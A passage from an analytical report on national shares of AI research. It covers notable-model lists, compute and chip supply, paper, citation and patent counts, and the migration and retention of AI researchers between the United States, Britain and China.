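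The large-scale list may undercount American models. It includes a model only if Epoch AI knows or can estimate its training compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish many of the details that would help. Epoch AI also made a particular effort to search Chinese sources. Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify for the notable list, so Epoch AI used its full database to study Chinese training compute.

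### What a hand-picked list can support

Despite these problems, the notable-model count can support claims about large differences. The United States had ten times as many notable models as South Korea in 2025, and fifty times as many as France. No plausible number of overlooked models would close those gaps or erase the joint lead of the United States and China, which together had 80 of the 95 models.

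The list isn't precise enough to separate a share of 54% from one of 46%, so it can't reliably show whether most notable models come from the United States and Britain. A few late additions or staff decisions could move the figure above or below half.

Epoch AI's database is weakest for the early history of the field. Of the 3,545 models in the whole database in June 2026, only 215 date from before 2010. Epoch AI found these early models mainly in textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically. Schmidhuber complains that such accounts overlook work from outside the English-speaking countries, so a database compiled from them can't be used to test whether he is right.

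Even a perfect list would count a model that changed the field the same as one that held a benchmark record for a month. Like any count of published work, it would also leave out work that came close behind, so the world's loss without the two countries could be much smaller or much larger than 54%.

### Where the computing power is

The United States leads more clearly in computing power than in any count of models. Computing power also affects the pace of AI progress more directly, because a laboratory that loses access to its chips can't train its next model, however good its researchers are.

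Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of Epoch AI's notable models and splits each joint model equally among its countries. In his data, which run to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. The largest models make up most of the total, so a single one can outweigh dozens of smaller ones.

However, some of these numbers are guesses. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. A high-scoring American model is then recorded as compute-intensive because of its scores, so its estimate can't be independent evidence that more compute produced the American lead.

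Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, counting Chinese-made chips. All other countries share the remaining 18%, so Britain can add only a modest amount to the American figure.

An earlier estimate by a different method is close to this. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, gives the United States 74% of AI supercomputer capacity, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%, which leaves about 7% for Britain and all other countries. These figures go up to July 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world's total, because they exclude machines that Epoch AI could not identify.

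The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute) by the end of 2025, with a possible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

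Smuggling on that scale would still leave China with less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%, or about 17% at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

Britain has little of this hardware. In 2024 it added 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Haag, while the United States added 5.8. Counts of data centres are misleading because the centres vary so much in size. Britain had 484 that year and China had 379, but China has nearly eight times as many installed servers. Britain's importance to AI has to come from its researchers, because its computing power is too small to matter much to the world total.

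Compute is also hard to attribute to a country, because a chip's location, owner and user can be in three different countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and a developer in Paris can rent chips in Virginia. This share therefore measures how much compute American law and power cuts could affect, but not how much American researchers use.

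These shares could also change faster than a country's share of experienced researchers. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the chips sold in the past year would make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A country that bought half of the new chips for a year would end it with at least 30% of the world's total, even if it started with none. The American lead depends on continued buying, which American companies have so far kept up.

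### Dependence on TSMC

Most of the chips in American data centres come from Taiwan. Nvidia, which supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, designs its chips in the United States but has no factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and relies on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to print the finest patterns.

Losing Taiwan's factories would do more immediate damage to the supply of compute than losing any of the countries that Stanford HAI credits with a single model for 2025. Laboratories could continue their research on existing chips, but in the worst case the supply of compute would stop growing. If chip sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped for a year, the world would end that year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. In practice, other manufacturers would still make some chips.

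A disruption in the supply of chips might hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so the estimate covers whole economies rather than AI laboratories in particular. China's large electronics industry could be badly hit even if Chinese AI developers had enough chips in stock.

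Moving chip production is possible but slow. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020, and its American expansion began operating in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This took about five years even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and still had its factories in Taiwan. A competitor without that knowledge would probably need longer.

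## Papers, citations and patents by country

The United States leads in computing power, but China publishes more AI research. The United States and Britain together produce about 15% of the world's AI papers, down from about 36% in 2000. However, roughly half of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 had at least one author from one of the two countries. These counts cover only published work, and the companies behind the leading models now keep many of their methods secret.

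### Papers with no known country

Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications. It takes the English-language papers that OpenAlex lists under computer science, and a program identifies those about AI by comparing each title and abstract with a list of about 2,400 AI topics. This method found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, compared with 102,000 for 2013. It leaves out papers in Chinese or Japanese, and AI research that OpenAlex lists under other subjects, such as the social sciences.

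Each paper counts once for each country where its authors work. The country is unknown for 39.3% of the 2024 total, usually because the catalogue doesn't list the author's employer. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives an unknown share for 2023 that is only about half as large. The last two columns of the table show each country's share when papers with no known country are excluded.

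| | 2023, as published | 2024, as published | 2023, known papers only | 2024, known papers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe, including Britain | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

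Missing records made every country's published share of papers appear to fall by around a fifth or a quarter in a single year. Among papers with a known country, China's share didn't change and the American share rose slightly.

The papers whose country is unknown also make close rankings unreliable. India is ahead of the United States by 0.3 percentage points, and a slight difference in how often each country's records are incomplete could reverse that. China's lead over the United States is much safer. The United States' share of the known papers is 17 points lower than China's, and its share of the unknown papers would have to be 27 points higher for the two countries to be level.

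The unknown papers probably matter less than their number suggests. In 2023 they made up 20.7% of papers but received only 7.5% of citations in later papers, a rough measure of influence. On average, they were cited about a third as often as the other papers.

China also leads in citations, with 20.6% of the 2024 total, followed by Europe with 19.5% and the United States with 12.6%. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper drew about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese paper, and about as many as the average European one.

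### Shares since 2000

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) covers a longer period, using files that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, prepares from OpenAlex. The files use fractional counting, which splits the credit for a paper equally among its authors. In an example from the OECD's methodological note, *OpenAlex*, a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, so the United States gets 4/6 of the credit and the other two countries get 1/6 each.

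If a paper has authors from three countries and two-thirds of them are American, Stanford HAI's full counting credits each country with a whole paper, and so counts the paper three times. Dividing the credit evenly between countries would give the United States a third, and dividing it by author would give it two-thirds. Full counting favors countries whose researchers are often a minority of the authors on foreign projects.

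These are Hung's shares of the world's AI papers, with the American and British figures added together in the third row:

| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| **US and UK together** | **35.6%** | **28.0%** | **18.9%** | **19.9%** | **22.6%** | **14.8%** |
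| European Union, without the UK | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| India | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The United States and Britain together published well under half of the papers in every year shown, and in 2000 the countries now in the European Union published more than the United States. Because the world total grew quickly, a falling share doesn't mean that American or British researchers wrote fewer papers.

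Figures for single years in this table may be unreliable. China's share drops from 28.7% to 17.0% between 2010 and 2015, then doubles by 2025. A change in OpenAlex's coverage seems a more likely cause than a collapse in Chinese research. OpenAlex lists authors' employers for only about 51% of AI papers, and the 2025 figures are provisional. Still, the American share of 12.0% matches that for known papers in the previous table, even though the two sources define AI and count joint papers differently.

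Hung also argues that China now leads in quality, because it produced about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025, compared with 13–14% each for the United States and the European Union. But the threshold for high impact is very low. The OECD puts a paper in its top category if it has averaged more than 0.946 citations per year. If Hung uses this definition, as his use of the OECD's files suggests, a paper from 2025 could qualify with a single citation by the end of that year.

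His figures for average citations are harder to accept. He puts China at about 38 citations per paper in 2025 and the United States at about 15, and says that China moved ahead around 2018. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technologies, reports the opposite for papers from 2017 to 2022. The average American paper had 42.8 citations and the average Chinese one had 22.1, while the average for all AI papers was 21. For his figure to be right, Chinese papers published in 2025 would have had to collect far more citations in a few months than the average AI paper had collected in several years.

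One of Hung's tests bears on whether other countries depend on American research. He used a Granger causality test, which checks whether one country's share in earlier years helps to predict another's later share. Among China, India, the United States and the European Union, he found two such links. The American share helped to predict the Chinese one (p = 0.017), and the European share helped to predict the American one (p = 0.039). The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real link.

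The first link is weak evidence that Chinese researchers follow American ones. There are twelve possible links among four places, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 through luck alone. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so growth in one country pushes the others' shares down even if their researchers don't influence each other. Hung calls his explanations speculative.

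### Earlier decades and other databases

Statistics for the years before 2000 are scarce. Ho and Wang's *A bibliometric analysis of artificial intelligence publications from 1991 to 2018* examined 13,251 articles from the Science Citation Index Expanded. The United States ranked first in total articles, single-country articles, international collaborations and citations per article. This supports American leadership in the 1990s and 2000s, but the sample is a small part of the field, and the index mainly covers journals, while many important machine-learning papers appeared at conferences. Comparable counts for the 1950s to the 1980s are hard to find, so the landmarks remain the main evidence for that period.

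The choice of database can change which country comes first. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* counts 772,000 papers from the United States in the decade to 2023, or 30% of the total, and 465,000 from China, or 18%. ETO puts China ahead for 2017–2022, with 26% of papers to the United States' 17%. The two sources cover different periods and also define AI differently. Digital Science includes subjects as far from the core of the field as computational mathematics.

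### The most-cited papers

Measures that favour influential work have usually ranked the United States above China. For 2011–2015, Times Higher Education found that China published the most AI papers but ranked 34th in citation impact, adjusted for subject and year. The United States was second in volume, with about 25,500 papers, and fourth in impact, behind Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong. Britain was fourth in volume, with about 10,100 papers.

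ETO's figures for 2017–2022 imply that American papers had more citations in total than Chinese papers, about 9.9 million to 7.7 million, although there were a third fewer of them. The American lead was larger at conferences. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), American work received 40.1% of the citations to AI conference papers in 2020, compared with 11.8% for China and 10.9% for the European Union. The 12.6% figure for 2024 includes journals and preprints and comes from a different database, so the gap between it and the 40.1% doesn't show that American influence collapsed.

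Britain also does better among influential papers. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) finds American authors on 45% of highly cited AI articles, Chinese authors on 16% and British authors on 13%. The British articles averaged 282 citations, the American ones 268 and the Chinese ones 212.

First authors were in the United States for 35% of the articles and in Britain for 8.6%, or about 44% together, which is less than a majority. Each article has only one first author, usually the person who did most of the work, so this method counts each article once. The two countries' shares under full counting add up to 58%, but that sum counts articles with authors in both countries twice.

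Stanford HAI compiles the most selective list. It takes each year's 150 most-cited AI papers from OpenAlex and narrows them to 100 after checking other citation databases. The list uses full counting, so a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

| Year of publication | United States | China | United Kingdom | Written by companies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 10 or fewer | 17 |
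| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 7 or fewer | 19 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 9 | 6 |

Authors in the United States or Britain contributed to between 46 and 55 of the 100 papers for 2024, depending on how many of Britain's nine also had American authors. The ten places on Stanford HAI's chart have 155 credits in total for that year, and the two countries hold at most 55, or 35%. A writer could therefore use the same list to say that the two countries contributed to about half of the top papers or that they received about a third of the credit.

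Whether the United States is still ahead of China depends on how Hong Kong's 15 papers are counted. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, includes Hong Kong in China's 2024 total of 56. That is exactly the mainland's 41 plus Hong Kong's 15, so the bank seems to have counted papers with authors in both places twice. But if just six of the Hong Kong papers had no mainland author, the combined Chinese total would be 47, one more than the American total.

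Britain's count of nine papers may understate its research. For this list, Stanford HAI assigns organisations to countries by their headquarters, so papers from DeepMind's London offices may count as American. The figures for 2024 may also change as the papers gather more citations.

MUFG reproduces figures from The Economist on papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Each paper is assigned to the country where its first author works, which avoids double counting. In 2016 the United States ranked first, Britain second and China fourth. By 2025 China was first with 2,152 papers, followed by the United States with 1,810, South Korea with 244 and Britain with 230. The claim that research is concentrated in the United States and Britain therefore fit the conference's rankings in 2016, but China now has more papers than the two countries combined.

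### Patents

Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. China had 74.2% of the 2024 total, the United States 12.1% and Europe 3%. The American share was 42.8% in 2015.

These patent shares measure where companies seek patents at least as much as where they invent. Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the office that first granted it, so an invention made in London but first patented in the United States counts as American. On this measure, Britain has 0.6 AI patents per 100,000 people, or roughly 400 patents, which is 0.3% of the world's total. British researchers' share of AI inventions may be higher.

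China's total is also less impressive when quality is considered. According to MUFG, less than 10% of China's generative-AI patent applications are filed abroad. The rest only have to satisfy Chinese examiners. Filing in several countries is expensive, so a company that files only at home may expect the invention to have little value elsewhere.

American patents look far more influential when measured by forward citations, the references that newer patents make to older ones. The United States had 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents over 2010–2024, and China had 29.8%. Comparing the US share of citations with the 12.1% US share of grants exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers fifteen years and the second only one. The United States had a much larger share of grants earlier in that period, and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

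Home bias also distorts the comparison. In every country, most patent citations go to domestic patents, partly because applicants and examiners know them better and can read them more easily. Long reference lists in a country's patents therefore raise that country's own citation count. American law encourages long lists by requiring applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 American patents with 20 references each and 300 Chinese patents with five references each, and that 80% of all references are domestic:

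| | To American patents | To Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| References in American patents | 1,600 | 400 |
| References in Chinese patents | 300 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **1,900 (54%)** | **1,600 (46%)** |

In the example, the United States has 25% of the patents but receives 54% of the citations, even though nothing makes its inventions better. Chinese patents also receive more citations from abroad than American ones. Stanford HAI finds a similar imbalance in real data, where American filings often cite Chinese patents but Chinese filings cite American patents much less.

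Some of the American advantage is probably real. Only 19% of American AI patents have never been cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones, although home bias and long reference lists also help American patents get cited. Older statistics can't settle the question. Stanford HAI left national shares out of the main text of *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* because only 8% of the patent records included a country.

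### What happens when leading laboratories publish less

Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 without outside partners, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. The number they wrote with universities fell from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI attributes the decline to competition, which has led many company laboratories to publish less often or to disclose less when they do.

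A highly cited paper may contain very little information about how a system was built. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited papers of 2023, yet the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Other researchers could cite the report because they had used GPT-4 or compared their own systems with it, but they couldn't learn from it how to build a similar model.

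Secrecy may explain much of the American decline among top papers. The list always has 100 places, so when an American company withholds a paper that would have qualified, another takes its place, wherever it comes from. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of papers by companies alone fell by 13 and the American total fell by 12. But part of the decline probably reflects stronger research elsewhere, because not all of the missing company papers would have been American, and the American total had already fallen by six between 2021 and 2022, when companies were publishing slightly more of the top papers.

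The same problem affects paper counts. Hung suggests that the American share has shrunk partly because researchers have left universities for companies, whose work is less likely to reach OpenAlex. Companies still contributed to about a quarter of American AI papers in 2024, but a company can publish hundreds of minor papers while keeping secret the few methods that give its best model an advantage.

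This helps explain why China leads in papers, citations and patents while the United States leads in notable models. China's lead in papers is good evidence that it has a large and capable research community, but it isn't evidence that Chinese laboratories are about to overtake American ones at the frontier. Nor is the falling American share evidence that American laboratories are discovering less.

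Published papers are more useful for judging what other countries would lose, because they are the part of American and British research that everyone can use. Researchers everywhere would lose a large share of the work they now cite most if American universities stopped publishing. If an American company that already keeps its methods secret closed, the best AI systems available might be less capable, but researchers in other countries would lose few ideas that they had been able to read. As American companies become more secretive, the rest of the world depends less on their papers, but fewer people know how to build the most capable systems.

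## Where AI researchers were trained and where they work

An American company can keep a method unpublished, but the people who developed it can leave for another company or country. Many of them came from abroad. In 2019, 59% of authors at a leading AI conference worked in the United States, but only about 20% had earned their first degree there. AI research has therefore been much more concentrated by where researchers work than by where they come from. If these researchers worked elsewhere, the loss to the world would depend on how much working in the United States adds to their output.

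"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, has eight authors. All of them did the work at Google, so the paper counts as American under the workplace rule. But only Noam Shazeer took his first degree in the United States. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar took theirs in India, and the other five took theirs in Britain, Canada, Germany, Poland and Ukraine, one in each country. If credit were split by first degree, the United States and Britain would each get an eighth.

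### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The conference figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew random samples of papers accepted at NeurIPS and looked up every author's first degree, graduate study and workplace. The 2019 sample had 175 papers with 675 authors, and the 2022 sample had 186 papers with 867 authors.

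MacroPolo's tracker treats the country where a researcher earned their first degree as their country of origin. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and earned a first degree at MIT therefore counts as American, so the tracker probably understates how many researchers in the United States are immigrants.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 31% of the 2019 sample's authors at American institutions had a first degree from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from Europe and India. If American institutions had employed only people with American first degrees, their share of the conference's authors would have been about 18% instead of 59%. Of the authors who had studied in China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

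MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that where AI researchers trained and worked had changed a good deal by 2022. The table adds 2025 figures from a count by The Economist.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% | about 34% (first authors only) |

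MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. The American share of authors fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2022, which is too much to be chance. The slight gain MacroPolo reports for Britain could be chance. The United States alone had a majority of the authors in 2019, but by 2022 Britain would have needed 8% for the two countries together to have half.

Researchers also became less likely to work abroad. In 2022, 42% of the authors were working outside their home country, down from 55% in 2019. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had left India, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had stayed. People of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of the researchers working in the United States in 2022, up from 58% in 2019.

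### Authors at NeurIPS in 2025

Half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference had started out in China, according to figures from The Economist reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Nearly 70% of those with a Chinese first degree were working or studying in China, and nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese.

These percentages imply that Chinese institutions employ very few authors who took their first degrees abroad. If half of all authors have Chinese first degrees and 70% of that group work in China, then Chinese-educated authors working in China make up about 35% of the total. All authors working in China make up about 37%, which leaves only about two percentage points for people with first degrees from other countries. In 2019, by contrast, more than two thirds of the authors at American institutions had taken their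 first degrees outside the United States.

Most of China's gain came from new researchers who never left the country, rather than from Chinese researchers leaving foreign laboratories. Authors with Chinese first degrees who worked outside China made up about 18% of the conference in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, but the conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers to 5,290 over that period, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Unless papers now have far fewer authors, about three times as many of these researchers were abroad in 2025 as in 2019.

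The 2025 conference is a weaker guide to who builds the best systems than the 2019 one was, because American companies now publish less. The American share of people doing frontier research could therefore be higher than a third.

### Who stayed in the United States

The 2019 sample included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025 and found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. The United States lost an average of a little over 2% of the group each year.

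Chinese AI researchers in the United States had many reasons to leave. From 2018, the American government restricted or proposed to restrict visas for Chinese students, and applicants waited a long time for renewals. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. Flights between the two countries are still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level. Even so, these researchers stayed at about the same rate as earlier ones. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates remained for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*.

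In a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, Simon (2026) calls this record a "capture effect" and argues that the US government underestimates how much the country has gained from it.

NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from an institute at the University of Virginia, appears to contradict this. It used publication records from fifteen leading AI venues and found that American retention of researchers had fallen steadily since 2009. It also found that the share of the world's top AI researchers trained in the United States had dropped from about 30% before 2016 to below 20% since 2020.

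Both findings can be true because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in American research in 2019, whereas the institute's figures cover researchers of every nationality and include new graduates. People with a professorship or a job at Google have more reason to stay than people who have just finished a doctorate. The drop in training is also measured as a share, so it partly reflects how many more people China was training.

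A follow-up of people who came to the United States also leaves out those who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States is losing ground in attracting researchers in the first place, and the rising number of Chinese researchers who stay at home supports this view.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the 2025 reasoning method, is the best-known test of whether China needs American training to produce strong AI researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to trace the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States.

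Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors, with a similar result. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The core team looks more international, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have been in China throughout.

These records contain errors. OpenAlex can merge people who share a name, and many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who have moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. They also place a DeepSeek author at a children's hospital in Boston. Mistakes like these add foreign ties that don't exist, so the true share who never left China may be higher than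 55%. But someone who took an American master's degree without publishing anything would look as if they had never left China.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude from the update that American institutions train researchers and then fail to keep them, since 70.3% of its internationally mobile authors ended up in China. The sample can't support this conclusion because everyone in it worked on papers from a Chinese company, so most of them were bound to be in China. A survey of Chinese-born staff at OpenAI would be just as poor a measure of retention, because it would find that nearly all of them had stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for measuring retention because they started with people in the United States and then checked where they went.

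The DeepSeek studies show that a laboratory whose staff mostly trained in China can produce methods that researchers elsewhere adopt. This only partly weakens the claim that nobody else could have done the work of American researchers, because DeepSeek's staff could still read American papers.

### Migration to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% from 2017 to 2025, and by 80% from 2024 to 2025. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the total decline came in the last year.

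The chart accompanying this finding shows a twelve-month rolling average of net flow to the United States (arrivals minus departures), which peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was down to 26.0 in 2025. If the headline percentages describe the same series, net flow was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024, so it grew for several years before falling sharply. The net figure doesn't show whether fewer people arrived or more left, since a net flow of 26 could mean 50 arrivals and 24 departures or 500 arrivals and 474 departures.

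Even in 2025, more researchers moved to the United States than left it. Britain's net flow was also positive, at 5.2, the second highest of the 21 countries on the chart. Britain gained slightly more researchers than the United States did, relative to the number already in each country.

A collapse in the flow only slowly changes the number of researchers in the country. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. If the rolling average is monthly, the 2025 rate would add about 310 people in a year, or 0.14% of that total, and the 2022 rate would have added nearly 4,000, or 1.8%. Ten years at the 2025 rate instead of the 2022 rate would leave the United States with about 36,000 fewer researchers, equal to 16% of its present total. That would be a serious loss by the mid-2030s, but the lower rate would hardly affect research next year unless the missing arrivals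 were unusually good.

The data, supplied by the company Zeki, also leave out researchers in China. They may therefore miss moves between China and the United States, which other data suggest are the most important. The United States and Britain have 49% of the researchers in the 21 countries listed, but adding China would lower that share considerably.

The decline coincides with tighter American immigration policy, but these data can't show how much of it the policy caused. One of the best-known measures, President Trump's $100,000 fee on most new H-1B visas for skilled workers, dates from September 2025, so it could have affected only the last months of the series. American student visas fell by 70% between the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, when the pandemic closed borders, but the net flow of AI researchers peaked two years later. At least then, people seem to have postponed their moves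 rather than given them up.

### Migration and joint work between the United States and China

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study of AI scientists moving between China and the United States. It covers about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 scientists from 2000 to 2021. Each country was the other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. Judging by their names, at least 96% of those moving in each direction had Asian ancestry. The study leaves out anyone who moved before publishing a paper, so it misses most students.

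Those who moved kept working with people in the country they had left. The researchers compared each group of movers with scientists in the same country who had similar career lengths, numbers of papers and citations but hadn't made the move:

| | Moved from the other country | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China who work with co-authors in the United States | 54% | 3% |
| Scientists in the United States who work with co-authors in China | 42% | 1.5% |

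Scientists who move between the United States and China often keep working for years with colleagues in the country they left. Among those who moved to China, 57% were working with colleagues in the United States immediately after the move, and 36% were a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share working with colleagues in China rose from 45% to 51%. So colleagues in the United States often keep some access to the ideas of researchers who leave.

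AlShebli and colleagues also compared the citations of joint papers with those of papers that either country produced without the other. Because better-known institutions and larger teams are more likely to collaborate abroad, they matched joint papers with other papers from the same year, with the same team size and the same institution for the last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Chinese-led papers with an American partner received more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with a Chinese partner had no advantage in the first decade but a clear one in the last five years.

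The result held when the researchers compared papers by the same last author, and the advantage was larger in AI than in seven other branches of computer science. But matching can't remove every difference between projects. A laboratory head might save the most promising ideas for foreign collaborations, or foreign partners might join only projects that look promising.

Joint papers can also draw citations from two home countries. The researchers tried to account for this by excluding citations from the leading author's country, but they kept those from the partner's. An American-led paper could therefore still gain extra citations from the Chinese co-author's colleagues. Joint papers also appeared at a higher rate in five top AI conferences, which is more convincing evidence on this point because reviewers there don't see the authors' names.

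If collaboration does improve the work, a rule that cuts contact could slow AI research even if every researcher kept the same job. The United States might lose more than China. Its most influential partnerships were with China, whereas China's partnerships with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada were more influential than its partnerships with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and their data end before the boom in language models.

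### Does moving to the United States make researchers more productive?

If American laboratories attract people who would do equally good work anywhere, moving those people elsewhere would do little to slow progress. Testing this requires comparing equally able researchers who work in different places.

In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) followed about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They compared medallists who moved abroad with those who stayed at home, matching people who had the same score,競 year and country. They measured output mainly by mathematics publications weighted by citations. Those who moved to the United States produced four to six times as much as those who stayed at home, and those who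 moved to Britain produced more than twice as much.

The Olympiad score is useful because it measures talent before anyone chooses where to work. But research also takes ambition, persistence and an interest in open-ended problems, which a timed contest doesn't measure well. The medallists who most want a research career are likely to apply to American universities, and admissions staff choose the most promising applicants. So some of the difference in output between medallists who moved and those who stayed would have existed even if they had all stayed in their home countries.

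How the team located people may also have widened the gap. They could find a current job and location for only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home country. People who don't do research are harder to trace, so this assumption probably lowered the average output of the group that stayed. The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), partly answers this concern. Most of the difference came from academics in the United States outproducing academics who had stayed at home, and less of it came from people who had left research.

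Country of origin also affects research output. In an IMF analysis (2021), Olympiad participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same scores. Something about their later circumstances must therefore have held many of them back.

Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 participants, mostly recent ones. About two thirds of those from developing countries wanted to study in the United States, but only a quarter did, often because they couldn't afford it. In the 2021 version of their paper, the team estimated that removing such barriers could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%. In the published version, they estimated an increase of up to 50%, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

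A simpler calculation shows how much self-selection matters to such an estimate. If 25 of 100 medallists move to the United States and produce four units of research each, while the other 75 stay at home and produce one each, their total is 175. In a second scenario, another 41 move, which brings the number of movers up to the two thirds who want to move.

| What moving does for each additional migrant | New total | Increase |
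|---|---|---|
| Quadruples output (the whole gap is due to place) | 298 | 70% |
| Doubles output (the rest of the gap is self-selection) | 216 | 23% |
| Nothing (the whole gap is self-selection) | 175 | 0% |

The true effect is probably positive, given how badly off many mathematicians in poor countries are, but these data don't show how large it is. A lottery for visas or scholarships would give a better estimate, because winners and losers would be alike in ambition as well as talent.

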